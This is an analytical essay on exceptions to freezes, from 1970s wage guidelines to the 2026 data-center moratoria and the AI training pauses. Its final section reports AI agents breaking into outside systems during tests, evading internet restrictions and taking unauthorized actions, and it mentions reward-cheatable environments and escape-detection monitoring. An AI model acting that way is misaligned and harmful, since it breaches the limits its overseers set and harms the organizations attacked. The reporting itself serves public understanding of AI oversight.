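A defender of exceptions could reasonably argue that inflation, rather than exceptions, weakened the guidelines. According to GAO's *The Voluntary Pay And Price Standards Have Had No Discernible Effect* (1980), consumer prices rose at 13.1 percent a year in the first 21 months of the program, compared with 7.5 percent in the two years before it. At the earlier rate, a worker who got a 7 percent raise lost about half a percent of purchasing power in a year. At the later rate, the loss was more than 5 percent, about ten times as large, even though the guideline's wording had not changed.

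Tanner and Converse similarly report that as inflation rose, the council received more exception requests than it expected and viewed them with more sympathy. Pressure to loosen the standard also came from outside the exceptions process. Time's *Carter is flirting with no-standard standards* describes an advisory committee meeting at which Lane Kirkland of the AFL-CIO wanted to replace the standard with case-by-case settlements. Heath Larry, who represented manufacturers, argued just as firmly against an "à la carte" guide. Kirkland also quarreled with the council's director over whether unions should make up in wages what their members had lost to higher energy prices.

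Inflation was probably the main reason the guidelines broke down. The recorded exceptions were far too small to break them by themselves, and unions would have been unlikely to accept 7 percent raises for long while prices rose 13 percent, even if the council had never granted an exception.

But inflation and exceptions partly overlap as explanations. In the model, higher inflation produces more first requests, makes officials more likely to approve them, and leaves more people behind whenever one group gets a raise. In the catch-up claims, for example, inflation opened the gap between workers with and without cost-of-living clauses, individual cases brought it to the council's attention, and the council's first increase in the standard went to the workers without those clauses. The council might have done the same without those cases, since the gap was public knowledge, but the record doesn't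 show whether it would have.

GAO doubted that the guidelines had restrained wages or prices, which would mean there was little restraint for the exceptions to weaken. Inflation had not fallen, the country had not avoided a recession, and GAO's own statistical models showed no effect on wages or prices. The council and the White House budget office strongly disagreed. The council argued that inflation would have been even higher without the guidelines, but GAO found that the council's estimates shrank after minor changes to the method.

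The guidelines had other weaknesses. In the first 18 months the council publicly named only 23 violators, and the law forbade it to make the controls mandatory. The standards treated hospital costs and doctors' fees more leniently than other prices and left out many products whose prices were rising rapidly. GAO reviewed pay and price programs in five countries and found that inconsistent monetary and fiscal policies undermined them most often.

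### The slippery-slope argument

The case against a small exception usually depends on what it might lead to. In the example of the nurses, the argument runs as follows:

1. The nurses' raise is reasonable if nobody considers its consequences for later cases.
2. Some possible later exceptions, such as a raise for everyone who has fallen behind someone else, would do serious harm.
3. If officials grant the nurses' raise, they or their successors become more likely to grant the harmful exceptions.
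4. The harm, weighted by that extra likelihood, is greater than the good that the nurses' raise would do.

So officials should refuse the nurses.

In 1985, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the reasonable decision the "instant case" and the harmful one the "danger case". He separated the slippery-slope argument from the complaint that a stated reason is too broad. If an official gives the nurses their raise because they "fell behind", the same reason already covers most of the town. The official can fix that by giving a narrower reason, such as vacancies the hospital has failed to fill for six months. The slippery-slope argument is about what may happen even if the official chooses the reason carefully.

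Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, argues that officials can't count on granting the good case today and refusing the bad one tomorrow, because different people may make tomorrow's decision and draw the line elsewhere. He defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you like materially raises the chance that *others* will make a decision you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another law review article on slippery slope arguments, likewise claims only that one step makes the next more likely, not inevitable.

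Volokh describes several mechanisms that could support the third premise, mainly in legislatures and courts, though he thinks much of his analysis may apply to agencies too. People may ignore a series of small changes that they would resist as one large change, which is consistent with the gradual loosening of the tandem test. A commitment to equal treatment can also turn one exemption into many, as it did for the drivers and mechanics.

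Another mechanism depends on how voters rank the options. Suppose a nine-member town council must choose between a strict building moratorium, a moratorium with exceptions, and no moratorium.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who care most about equal treatment | Strict | None | With exceptions |
| Three who want to help hard cases | With exceptions | Strict | None |
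| Three who dislike moratoria | None | With exceptions | Strict |

The council votes six to three for a strict moratorium over none. Three members then want exceptions for hard cases, and these pass six to three because the three who oppose any moratorium prefer a weaker one. The remaining three, who care about equal treatment, now think the moratorium is unfair and join its opponents to end it, again by six to three. Everyone has voted honestly, yet the members who wanted to help hard cases are left with no moratorium, their last choice. If they had voted against the exceptions, the strict moratorium would have survived, which they would have preferred.

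This can't happen if every member ranks options by how close they are to that member's preferred level of strictness. Members who care about equal treatment don't rank them this way, because they prefer both extremes to the middle. Volokh notes that slippery slopes are unlikely among rational voters who have plenty of time and who do rank options by closeness. So the risk to a freeze depends on how many of its supporters would rather have no freeze than one with exceptions. The public's tolerance of large exclusions in 1971 suggests that this group may be fairly small, though people may resent favors to single firms more than large exclusions.

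The pay guidelines offer some support for the third premise, because near cases and new categories did widen the grounds for relief. They offer much less for the fourth, because the exceptions directly cost a few hundredths of a percent of pay and inflation explains most of the larger changes.

Volokh also points out that fear of a slippery slope can do harm, because people may refuse a good first step that nearly everyone would accept if they trusted it not to lead to further steps. His remedy is to limit the later steps in advance. Protecting a right in a constitution, for example, can make people more willing to accept small burdens on it. In a freeze, a cap such as the Pay Board's limit of 1.5 percentage points can have a similar effect, because an official can help the nurses without worrying that the next group will get 10 percent.

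### The commitment argument

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different argument for firmness in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defenses. But people know that once the houses are there, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So people build, and the government pays. Each of the government's decisions is sensible when it makes it, but the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

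Applied to a wage freeze, the argument has four premises:

1. The freeze works partly because people expect it to hold and make their plans accordingly.
2. Once someone has made other plans and would suffer from a refusal, officials will often find it better to grant relief.
3. People can foresee this, so some will create the situation that leads to relief.
4. The extra claims cost more than the relief is worth.

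If all four are true, officials should bind themselves in advance to refuse. Unlike the slippery-slope argument, this one doesn't require later officials to make a mistake, since the same wise official could decide every case and still face the problem.

GAO supports the first premise for pay guidelines in general. It argued that when people widely believe a program will succeed, that belief alone can lower inflation, because they set wages and prices accordingly. It also found that none of the programs it reviewed had sustained that belief for long.

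The pay guidelines show how the second and third premises could work. An employer and a union could sign a contract with a raise above the guideline, on the condition that the council granted an exception. About 16 percent of requests came from such contracts. The council then had to choose between approving the raise and disrupting a deal that the two sides had already made. Negotiators who knew that the council approved more than nine requests in ten had little reason to settle for 7 percent. This doesn't show that they wrote the contracts to pressure the council into approving the raise, since a law-abiding employer would also ask for approval before paying it.

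The fourth premise depends on how many applicants have a serious problem. Suppose 100 unions are negotiating during a freeze. Twenty have grievances so serious that a refusal would lead to a damaging strike. The other 80 would accept the freeze if they were sure of a refusal, but will ask for an exception if they expect to get one. If each exception does the public 1 unit of harm and each strike does 5, granting every request does 100 units of harm, and so does refusing every request. Refusing everyone is worse if more than 20 unions have serious grievances, and better if fewer do. Officials who could identify the 20 serious cases and refuse the rest would limit the harm to 20 units, so it matters a great deal whether they can check an applicant's story.

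### Relief that keeps a rule in force

Both arguments compare a freeze that has exceptions with one that holds firm, but a freeze without exceptions may not last. Noland and Penniman observe that agencies are drawn to rules because they are general, that this generality is also a major source of criticism, and that one answer is a procedure for individual adjustments. If a hospital is about to close a ward and officials have no power to help it, the hospital's supporters will demand an end to the freeze. An exception for the hospital removes their reason to demand this and keeps everyone else under the rule.

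Strict promises can also be hard to believe. People may doubt a government that says it will let hospitals close before it grants an exception, just as they may doubt one that says it will let houses flood. Those who doubt it will plan on relief anyway. A promise to refuse most requests but help in a few defined emergencies is less strict, but officials are more likely to keep it.

The commitment argument is against letting officials reconsider, so it leaves room for clear exceptions. A rule that has them can bind officials as firmly as a rule with none. If the town announces from the start that a hospital may raise wages after six months of unfilled vacancies, and then sticks to that, nobody gains by pressing for more. The Little Steel formula was a commitment of this kind, but the pay council's category of gross inequity was not, because employers couldn't tell in advance what it covered.

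The reason officials give for an exemption also affects who can claim one next. Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy that when a court adopts a justification, later courts may feel bound to apply it to other cases. Those who want only the first result can therefore ask for it on narrower grounds. If an official exempts the nurses because their hospital is short of them, the technicians can claim the same exemption only if the hospital is short of technicians too.

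Drawing on lessons from the oil controls, ACUS similarly advised agencies to use different procedures for routine hardship cases and for cases with wider consequences. A fairly independent office can decide the routine ones. If a decision is likely to set a precedent, officials who answer for the policy as a whole should be closely involved, and the public should have a chance to comment. Under such a system, one official could have settled the laundry's late price review in an afternoon, while the bus drivers would have had to wait for the mechanics, the delivery drivers and the people who pay bus fares to comment.

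## Exemptions in data-center moratoria

A data center is a building full of computers that companies use to store data, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI systems. In 2026, American states, counties and towns began to freeze construction of new data centers, mostly because residents worried about electricity bills and water. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites a tracker that listed 127 moratoria by August, in addition to New York State's.

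Data-center moratoria generally stop officials from issuing permits for new buildings or connecting them to the power grid. Existing data centers keep running, and companies can still build in another state.

A short moratorium also takes a long time to affect the supply of compute. Matt Kimball, an industry analyst, told Network World that a data center opens three to five years after the developer chooses a site. Suppose a developer chose a site in July 2026 and planned to open in July 2030. A one-year freeze on permits would have no effect on how much compute is running during the freeze. It would delay the opening by at most a year, to July 2031, and by less if the developer spent the year arranging land, money and power.

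Kimball expects a few companies to move their servers just across the border from New York, and thinks cloud providers may steer new AI capacity to states such as Georgia, Ohio, Texas and Utah. A data center that goes to Ohio doesn't undermine the moratorium if New York's aim is to protect its own electricity customers and water, but for supporters who want to slow AI down, blocking that data center in New York achieves almost nothing, even though no exemption is involved.

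### Maine and the Jay mill

On April 14, 2026, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, the first statewide data-center moratorium to reach a governor. It would have stopped state and local officials from permitting data centers of 20 megawatts or more, enough to power about 18,000 homes, until November 1, 2027. Meanwhile, a 13-member council would have studied where large data centers should go and on what terms.

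The threshold excluded all of Maine's existing data centers. Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* puts their number at nine. All were below 20 megawatts, according to IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects*, and a new one at a former air force base could go ahead within the limit.

Maine's bill did not exempt a $550 million project in Jay, a town whose paper mill had closed in 2023. The developer, Tony McDonald, wanted to put a data center in the old mill buildings. Governor Janet Mills said on April 10 that the bill needed a carve-out for Jay. Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that lawmakers tried to add an exemption process aimed at Jay and at another proposed project in Sanford. This would formally have been an exemption, but its effect would have been close to granting two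 individual exceptions, like the law in Fuller's example that favored one city.

The legislature soundly defeated the amendment. Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, said the legislature had considered exempting projects over 20 megawatts and had chosen to exempt none. Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, and five days later its supporters fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. In her veto message (State of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay.

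### The case for and against exempting Jay

Mills argued that stopping this project would do little to protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment, which was the bill's purpose. The developers said they would avoid the usual harms by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, and the project still had to meet the state's ordinary environmental standards. Mills was also claiming hardship on behalf of the town, and the hardship was real. The project already had a contract and several permits, and the town had worked on it for two years after earlier plans for the mill failed. It promised more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and a good deal of property tax.

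The best reply is that nobody yet knew whether the Jay data center would be harmless. The council was supposed to find out how large data centers would affect Maine, and the exemption would have assumed the answer for the first one. Mills's other reasons could also apply to more towns. Other places in Maine have lost paper mills, and the proposed exemption process was already aimed at Sanford as well as Jay. Sachs also argued that the bill gave developers certainty about the rules. Developers who might qualify for an exemption have to guess whether they will get one.

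It was also unclear how large a project the legislature would be exempting. McDonald told IT Brew that the data center would probably start at 50 to 55 megawatts and could not exceed 82 (*After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward*, 2026). Sachs said he had told her in February that it would be between 150 and 225. McDonald replied that the higher figures were only what the utility thought it could supply without upgrading the grid. The Jay data center would have used as much power as four data centers just under the threshold if it ran at 82 megawatts, and as much as nearly twelve if it ran at 225. The legislature could have dealt with this uncertainty by capping the exemption at 82 megawatts.

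The claim of urgency is harder to assess. A town that loses 18 months of jobs and taxes doesn't get them back, but the mill would still have been there in November 2027. The main risk of a delay was that the developer would give up. McDonald said in March that the moratorium would cripple the project and that construction would begin in July. In June, even though no moratorium was in force, the company that was going to run the data center pulled out, according to NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). McDonald may have been sincere in March, but his July date was a poor guide to when work would start.

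Mills cited letters of support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that the developer had solicited local letters to give the governor "cover" for a veto. Asking supporters to write is ordinary lobbying, and many people in Jay probably wanted the jobs. But the letters are little evidence of how the project would affect electricity customers elsewhere in Maine.

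The legislature had the better argument on whether Jay merited an exemption, because it could not know the project's effects and had reason to doubt its size. But refusing the exemption put the whole moratorium at risk. Mills had stated her condition before the final vote, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's backers were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Unless Mills gave way, the choice was between a moratorium that exempted one or two projects and no moratorium. Lawmakers who wanted the freeze more than they disliked the Jay project should have accepted the exemption.

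The exemption would have barely weakened the freeze at first, because the Jay project stalled in June for other reasons and Maine would still have frozen almost every other large project. It would have mattered more in November, when McDonald's company revived its plans.

### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

New York's legislature passed its own moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop state permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had opposed a "flat-out moratorium" in May, did not sign it. On July 14 she instead issued Executive Order 62, which is narrower but took effect at once.

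The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain applications from data centers of 50 megawatts or more. It covers only *discretionary* permits, which officials may refuse on their own judgment. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, compares the order with the bill. Neither its summary nor a similar one from another firm describes a way for an individual applicant to ask for relief from the order.

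| | Maine bill | New York bill | New York order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in April 2026 | Passed; unsigned in late October | In force since July 14, 2026 |
| What it freezes | State and local permits | State permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Threshold | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Projects already under way | No exemption | Continue if construction has begun | Continue if the state had declared the application complete |
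| Case-by-case relief | None; lawmakers rejected an exemption process | None in the firms' summaries | None in the firms' summaries |
| End | November 1, 2027 | After one year | When the state finishes an environmental review |

The two New York measures protect different projects. Suppose one developer has started building a 100-megawatt data center but still needs a state water permit, and its application is missing documents. A second developer has not started building, but officials declared its application complete on July 10. The bill would let the first project continue and stop the second, while the order does the reverse.

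The bill's test is fairer in one respect, because a developer who has started to build has usually spent more money than one who has only filed papers, and whether an application is complete can depend on how quickly an official got to it. But developers can take advantage of the bill's test. It protects anyone who starts construction by the date the bill takes effect, and Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it. A developer with a 30-megawatt project, which the order does not cover, had months to begin digging. Developers could not do this under the order's test, which depended on what officials had done before July 14.

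Both measures also exclude facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Excluding medical records is sensible, but the research exclusion could cause problems. It covers certain academic facilities and a state-backed AI consortium. If an AI company said that training a new model was research, officials would have to interpret the exclusion to decide whether it also covers the company's data center. There were similar arguments over what counted as scientific whaling.

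The order may not cover projects that need only local approvals. In *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects this to become one of the most important questions for developers. The firm also notes that the order sets no deadline for the environmental review, although Hochul describes the moratorium as lasting a year. If the review runs late, the freeze will last longer, and developers waiting for permits will have stronger claims of hardship but no obvious body to hear them.

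Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told WXXI News that it prefers the order to the bill (*Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026). That is consistent with the order being weaker, but the bill would also make data centers produce their own energy, some of it renewable, and the group may object to that requirement more than to the bill's lower threshold.

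### How much capacity the exclusions leave free

By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to New York's grid. Hochul later said 30 applications were pending. If those are roughly the same projects, they average about 400 megawatts each, eight times the order's threshold.

The difference between a 20-megawatt threshold and a 50-megawatt one therefore matters less than it seems. Ten data centers of 49 megawatts each would total 490 megawatts, about 4 percent of the capacity developers have asked for. Developers would have to build about 245 of them to match that capacity.

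Developers might split large projects, however. A developer could replace a 200-megawatt data center with five 40-megawatt ones, all below the order's threshold. Staying below the bill's threshold would take eleven, which is much less practical. Jeremy Roberts, another analyst who spoke to Network World, expects companies that can't build at 50 megawatts to find ways to link smaller data centers. Whether splitting works depends largely on whether officials treat neighboring buildings as one facility. The wartime construction order prevented splitting by adding up a year's work.

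It is harder to estimate how much capacity falls outside the moratorium because an application was complete by July 14 or because a project needs no discretionary state permit. These could easily be the larger gaps, since one average-sized project has nearly as much capacity as the ten small ones combined. The 12,000-megawatt total is also a high estimate of what would be built, because developers can request a connection without committing to build anything.

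A local moratorium can close some of these gaps. In June the town of East Fishkill stopped new data centers for three years. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) says this blocked a proposed 1,000-megawatt project. That is about a twelfth of the capacity developers had requested in the state. The town's freeze can also outlast the governor's.

Most of the gaps in New York's order therefore come from its narrow scope. Its protection for complete applications, however, is an exemption, a form of grandfathering. Exceptions for single applicants appear not to have weakened the order, since the law firms describe no way to get one. Maine lost its entire moratorium in a dispute over an exemption that the legislature refused.

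### Texas and the federal bill

Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze all new grid connections for data centers, rather than permits, while the state carried out an energy audit. Slade, Stockton and colleagues describe the pause in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. The state's more than 400 existing data centers, which use 8 percent of its power, could keep operating.

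A freeze on connections may not stop a developer from constructing the building or running it on on-site generators. Exempting a data center with its own power plant is reasonable if the purpose is to protect the grid, but the exemption doesn't help neighbors who are worried about water or noise. In November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on approvals and construction. That would cover both self-powered data centers and construction that a connection freeze would allow.

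Only a national moratorium can stop developers from moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for one on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. The bills would freeze construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws that protect the public from the dangers of AI. Because the freeze would apply to construction, it could stop projects that already have all their permits, unless an exception let them finish.

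The bill's purpose also makes relocation a more serious problem than it is for New York. In *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that a blanket moratorium would hand AI over to China. Whether or not he is right, an American freeze can't stop anyone from building data centers abroad. That would matter to someone worried about AI itself, though it might not bother an electricity customer in Ohio.

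A freeze that stays in place until Congress passes other laws could last for years. In that time, hospitals might need more computers than their existing buildings can hold, and half-finished projects might fail, so requests for exemptions would become harder to refuse. As of July, congressional Democrats as a whole did not yet support the freeze.

### Lawsuits and repeals

Developers have challenged several local moratoria in court. After Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt one, a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no power over zoning. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and replaced it with a development checklist. The developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

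Letting that developer continue might have prevented the lawsuit, but the county would still have lacked the necessary power, and the next developer could have made the same argument. Repealing a moratorium for this reason ends all of its restrictions, however few exemptions it has.

In Chatham County, North Carolina, the dispute is about grandfathering. A company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the use was allowed. It argues that state law gives it *vested rights*, meaning a later rule change can't take away what the permit granted. This is the kind of claim a county should worry about, like that of the owner with the construction loan in an ordinary building moratorium.

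A grandfather clause would have avoided the lawsuit, but it would also have exempted the project, which may well be the main thing residents wanted to stop. The project is about nine times the size of the 82-megawatt one in Jay. If the court agrees with the company, however, state law will exempt the project anyway, and the county will also have paid for a lawsuit.

The developer of what would be California's largest data center has challenged Imperial County's moratorium on different grounds. The county adopted it as an emergency measure, which requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The developer says that local opposition is not such a threat, and at a hearing in July the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was preventing. If the developer wins, it will again be because the county lacked the authority to impose the freeze.

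New York's order could face similar questions. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of unsettled points includes the governor's power to suspend permits and the vested rights of developers who have already invested heavily.

According to Mondaq's alert, many moratoria end because officials have finished writing permanent standards. A repeal for that reason is a success. Hill County's checklist may be useful, but commissioners who adopt one under threat of a $100 million lawsuit are in a weak position to make it strict.

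### After the November elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other counts of the measures are slightly higher. Many of the measures apply only to data centers above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. State law often protects already approved projects, even if the measure does not exempt them.

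A 25-megawatt threshold can still stop a large project. In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78 percent of voters supported a measure with that threshold, blocking a $2 billion data center that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. A Kansas measure bases its threshold on water instead of power. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) reports that it imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons a day. A developer could avoid that ban by choosing a cooling system that needs less water, and many of the voters presumably want developers to do so.

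Eight Maine towns passed their own bans, seven of them for 180 days. O'Connor writes in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* that most such towns were unlikely ever to attract a large data center. These freezes therefore probably stop very little. O'Connor also reports that officials in Jay learned of the plan for their town from a newspaper, which is hard to reconcile with the two years of work Mills described.

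A statewide moratorium in Maine now looks much more likely. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said she would sign one, and Senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted the language of the vetoed bill. The moratorium could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both houses support it (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). But it would still end on November 1, 2027, so even if it became law at the start of January, it would last ten months instead of the 18 that its supporters wanted in the spring.

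The Jay project is back as well. *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center* (WSHU, 2026) reports that McDonald's company filed paperwork with state regulators in early November and said it intended to work with the same operator that had withdrawn in June. The company also said it had followed, as closely as possible, the draft recommendations of the advisory council that Mills set up after her veto. The case for an exemption is somewhat better than it was in April, since there are now draft standards to judge the project by. Pingree was not persuaded and said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers, according to Valigra's *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'* (2026). If the new bill has no exemption either, the project's future may depend on how many permits it can get before the bill takes effect.

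In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large data centers by executive order on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months. The state already has Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. A pause on new projects would presumably not apply to it. Nathan Small, an early backer of Jupiter in the legislature, now supports a moratorium. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the moratorium's original sponsors, told KRWG (*New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026) that she suspects Jupiter's supporters of joining the effort to weaken it. Small says he changed his position after hearing constituents' worries about electricity prices and water.

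Rao's warning about exempted firms applies here even if Small is sincere. A data center that is already open, or has all its approvals, gains from a freeze on its competitors, and National Law Review notes that such facilities may be able to charge higher rents. Their owners therefore have little reason to oppose a moratorium that grandfathers them, and some reason to want it extended. They have much more reason to oppose the permanent rules meant to follow, which might cover their facilities.

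Democrats in Arizona announced in November that they plan to take up a moratorium when the legislature meets in January. This gives developers about two months to get building permits first. They had a similar opportunity when the state budget suspended a tax exemption for new data centers for three years. Officials approved 107 applications for the exemption before the suspension took effect, according to Attorney General Kris Mayes, who supports the moratorium (Boan, *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*). More than 100 data centers are in development in the state. If the approvals cover most of them, the suspension has so far cost developers very little.

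## Exceptions to pauses on AI training and deployment

A moratorium on new data centers can take years to affect how much compute AI developers have, but a developer can stop training a model within hours. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, stopped part of their work after their models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Each company set the terms of its own pause, including which work could continue.

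### What a pause can stop

A developer first trains a model to predict huge amounts of text. The developer then uses *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever scored well. The tasks and their scoring make up an *environment*, such as a folder of broken software with a test for whether the model has fixed it. Staff also run *evaluations* to find out what the model can do, and they may use it for their own work before the public can.

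A pause can apply to research, internal deployment or external deployment, the three categories in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and pauses its release until September. The public can't misuse the model in those months, but employees can use it to help build its successor, so the developer may have a much stronger model by September. A pause on training would instead delay the successor while customers kept using the current model. An exception to a release pause therefore lets particular people use a capability that already exists, whereas an exception to a training pause may create a new one.

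When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it paused only the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. In mid-November the company still cited it as an example of a model it had held back.

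OpenAI restricted one ability of the original Astra instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems. This is an exemption for an essential need, since defenders may have to find a flaw before an attacker does.

### The company pauses of 2026

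These were the main pauses on training and evaluation:

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale work, other research, products | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence that models behave as intended | Restarted August 28; some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
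| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Tests of the company's defenses | Confidence in additional safeguards | Training resumed October 1 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Customers' use of models with safeguards | Better isolation and monitoring, and a set of practices for evaluators | Resumed by August 31 |
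| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL environments | Software that detects and blocks escape attempts, or a manual review | Most RL running by August 31; some environments still paused |

In July, right after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, and it kept much of the work on Astra paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. They gave priority to safety work and to *alignment*, which aims to make models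 behave as their developers intend. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI's two posts on the summer pauses and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contain no rule for exceptions, and news reports on the September pause don't mention one. The companies published many of the safeguards their work had to meet, but didn't say whether a manager could waive them for an urgent project or who would review such a request.

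Without such a rule, it is also hard to tell when exceptions have ended the pause. A company that clears one environment out of a hundred has made an exception, but if it clears 90, the pause is mostly over and the other ten are under a special restriction. The company can get from the first situation to the second without anyone having to decide when the pause ended.

Anthropic had a clearer procedure in April, before the break-ins. It froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system that ran them. Teams could repair their environments during the freeze, but each repaired one had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. It admits that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false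 alarms and that flawed environments stayed in training too long.

OpenAI uses a stricter default for alarms about its models' behavior. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity, so the work stops if an overworked team can't reach a decision. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but half an hour is too short to establish much beyond whether the alarm is false.

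### Who decided, and who could check

The companies made these decisions themselves. In August, OpenAI was following its own Preparedness Framework, which required it to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

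OpenAI's August and early September posts don't identify who ordered the pauses. Its November post mentions an internal Safety Advisory Group, which may review decisions about safeguards, and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which may oversee those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. A committee with that power could refuse an exception that managers wanted, if it learned of the request.

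Outsiders have to rely mostly on the companies' announcements. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI alone decided whether it had met that condition. Training resumed on October 1, which The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days after the pause began. But OpenAI gave its account of the restart on October 23, so people who followed the news may have thought for three more weeks that the pause was still in force.

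Anthropic's announcements were also confusing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents this as Anthropic having done the same as its rival. The two statements are compatible, since a model can go on training in the other environments, but they show that a company can describe nearly the same conduct either as a pause or as not needing one.

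*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes online commenters who suspected that a "safety pause" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but the commenters were right that an outsider would struggle to tell a real safety pause from a failed run.

### Safety testing as an exemption

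Safety testing is the most natural thing to exempt from an AI pause, because its results may determine when the pause can end. But the incidents that led to the summer pauses happened during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which staff had removed so that evaluators could measure what the models could do. The testers were in effect exempt from the safeguards, and that exemption allowed the harm to happen.

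Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It later concluded that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside organizations ran. People tend to watch an activity less closely if they exempted it because it seemed safe or well-intentioned.

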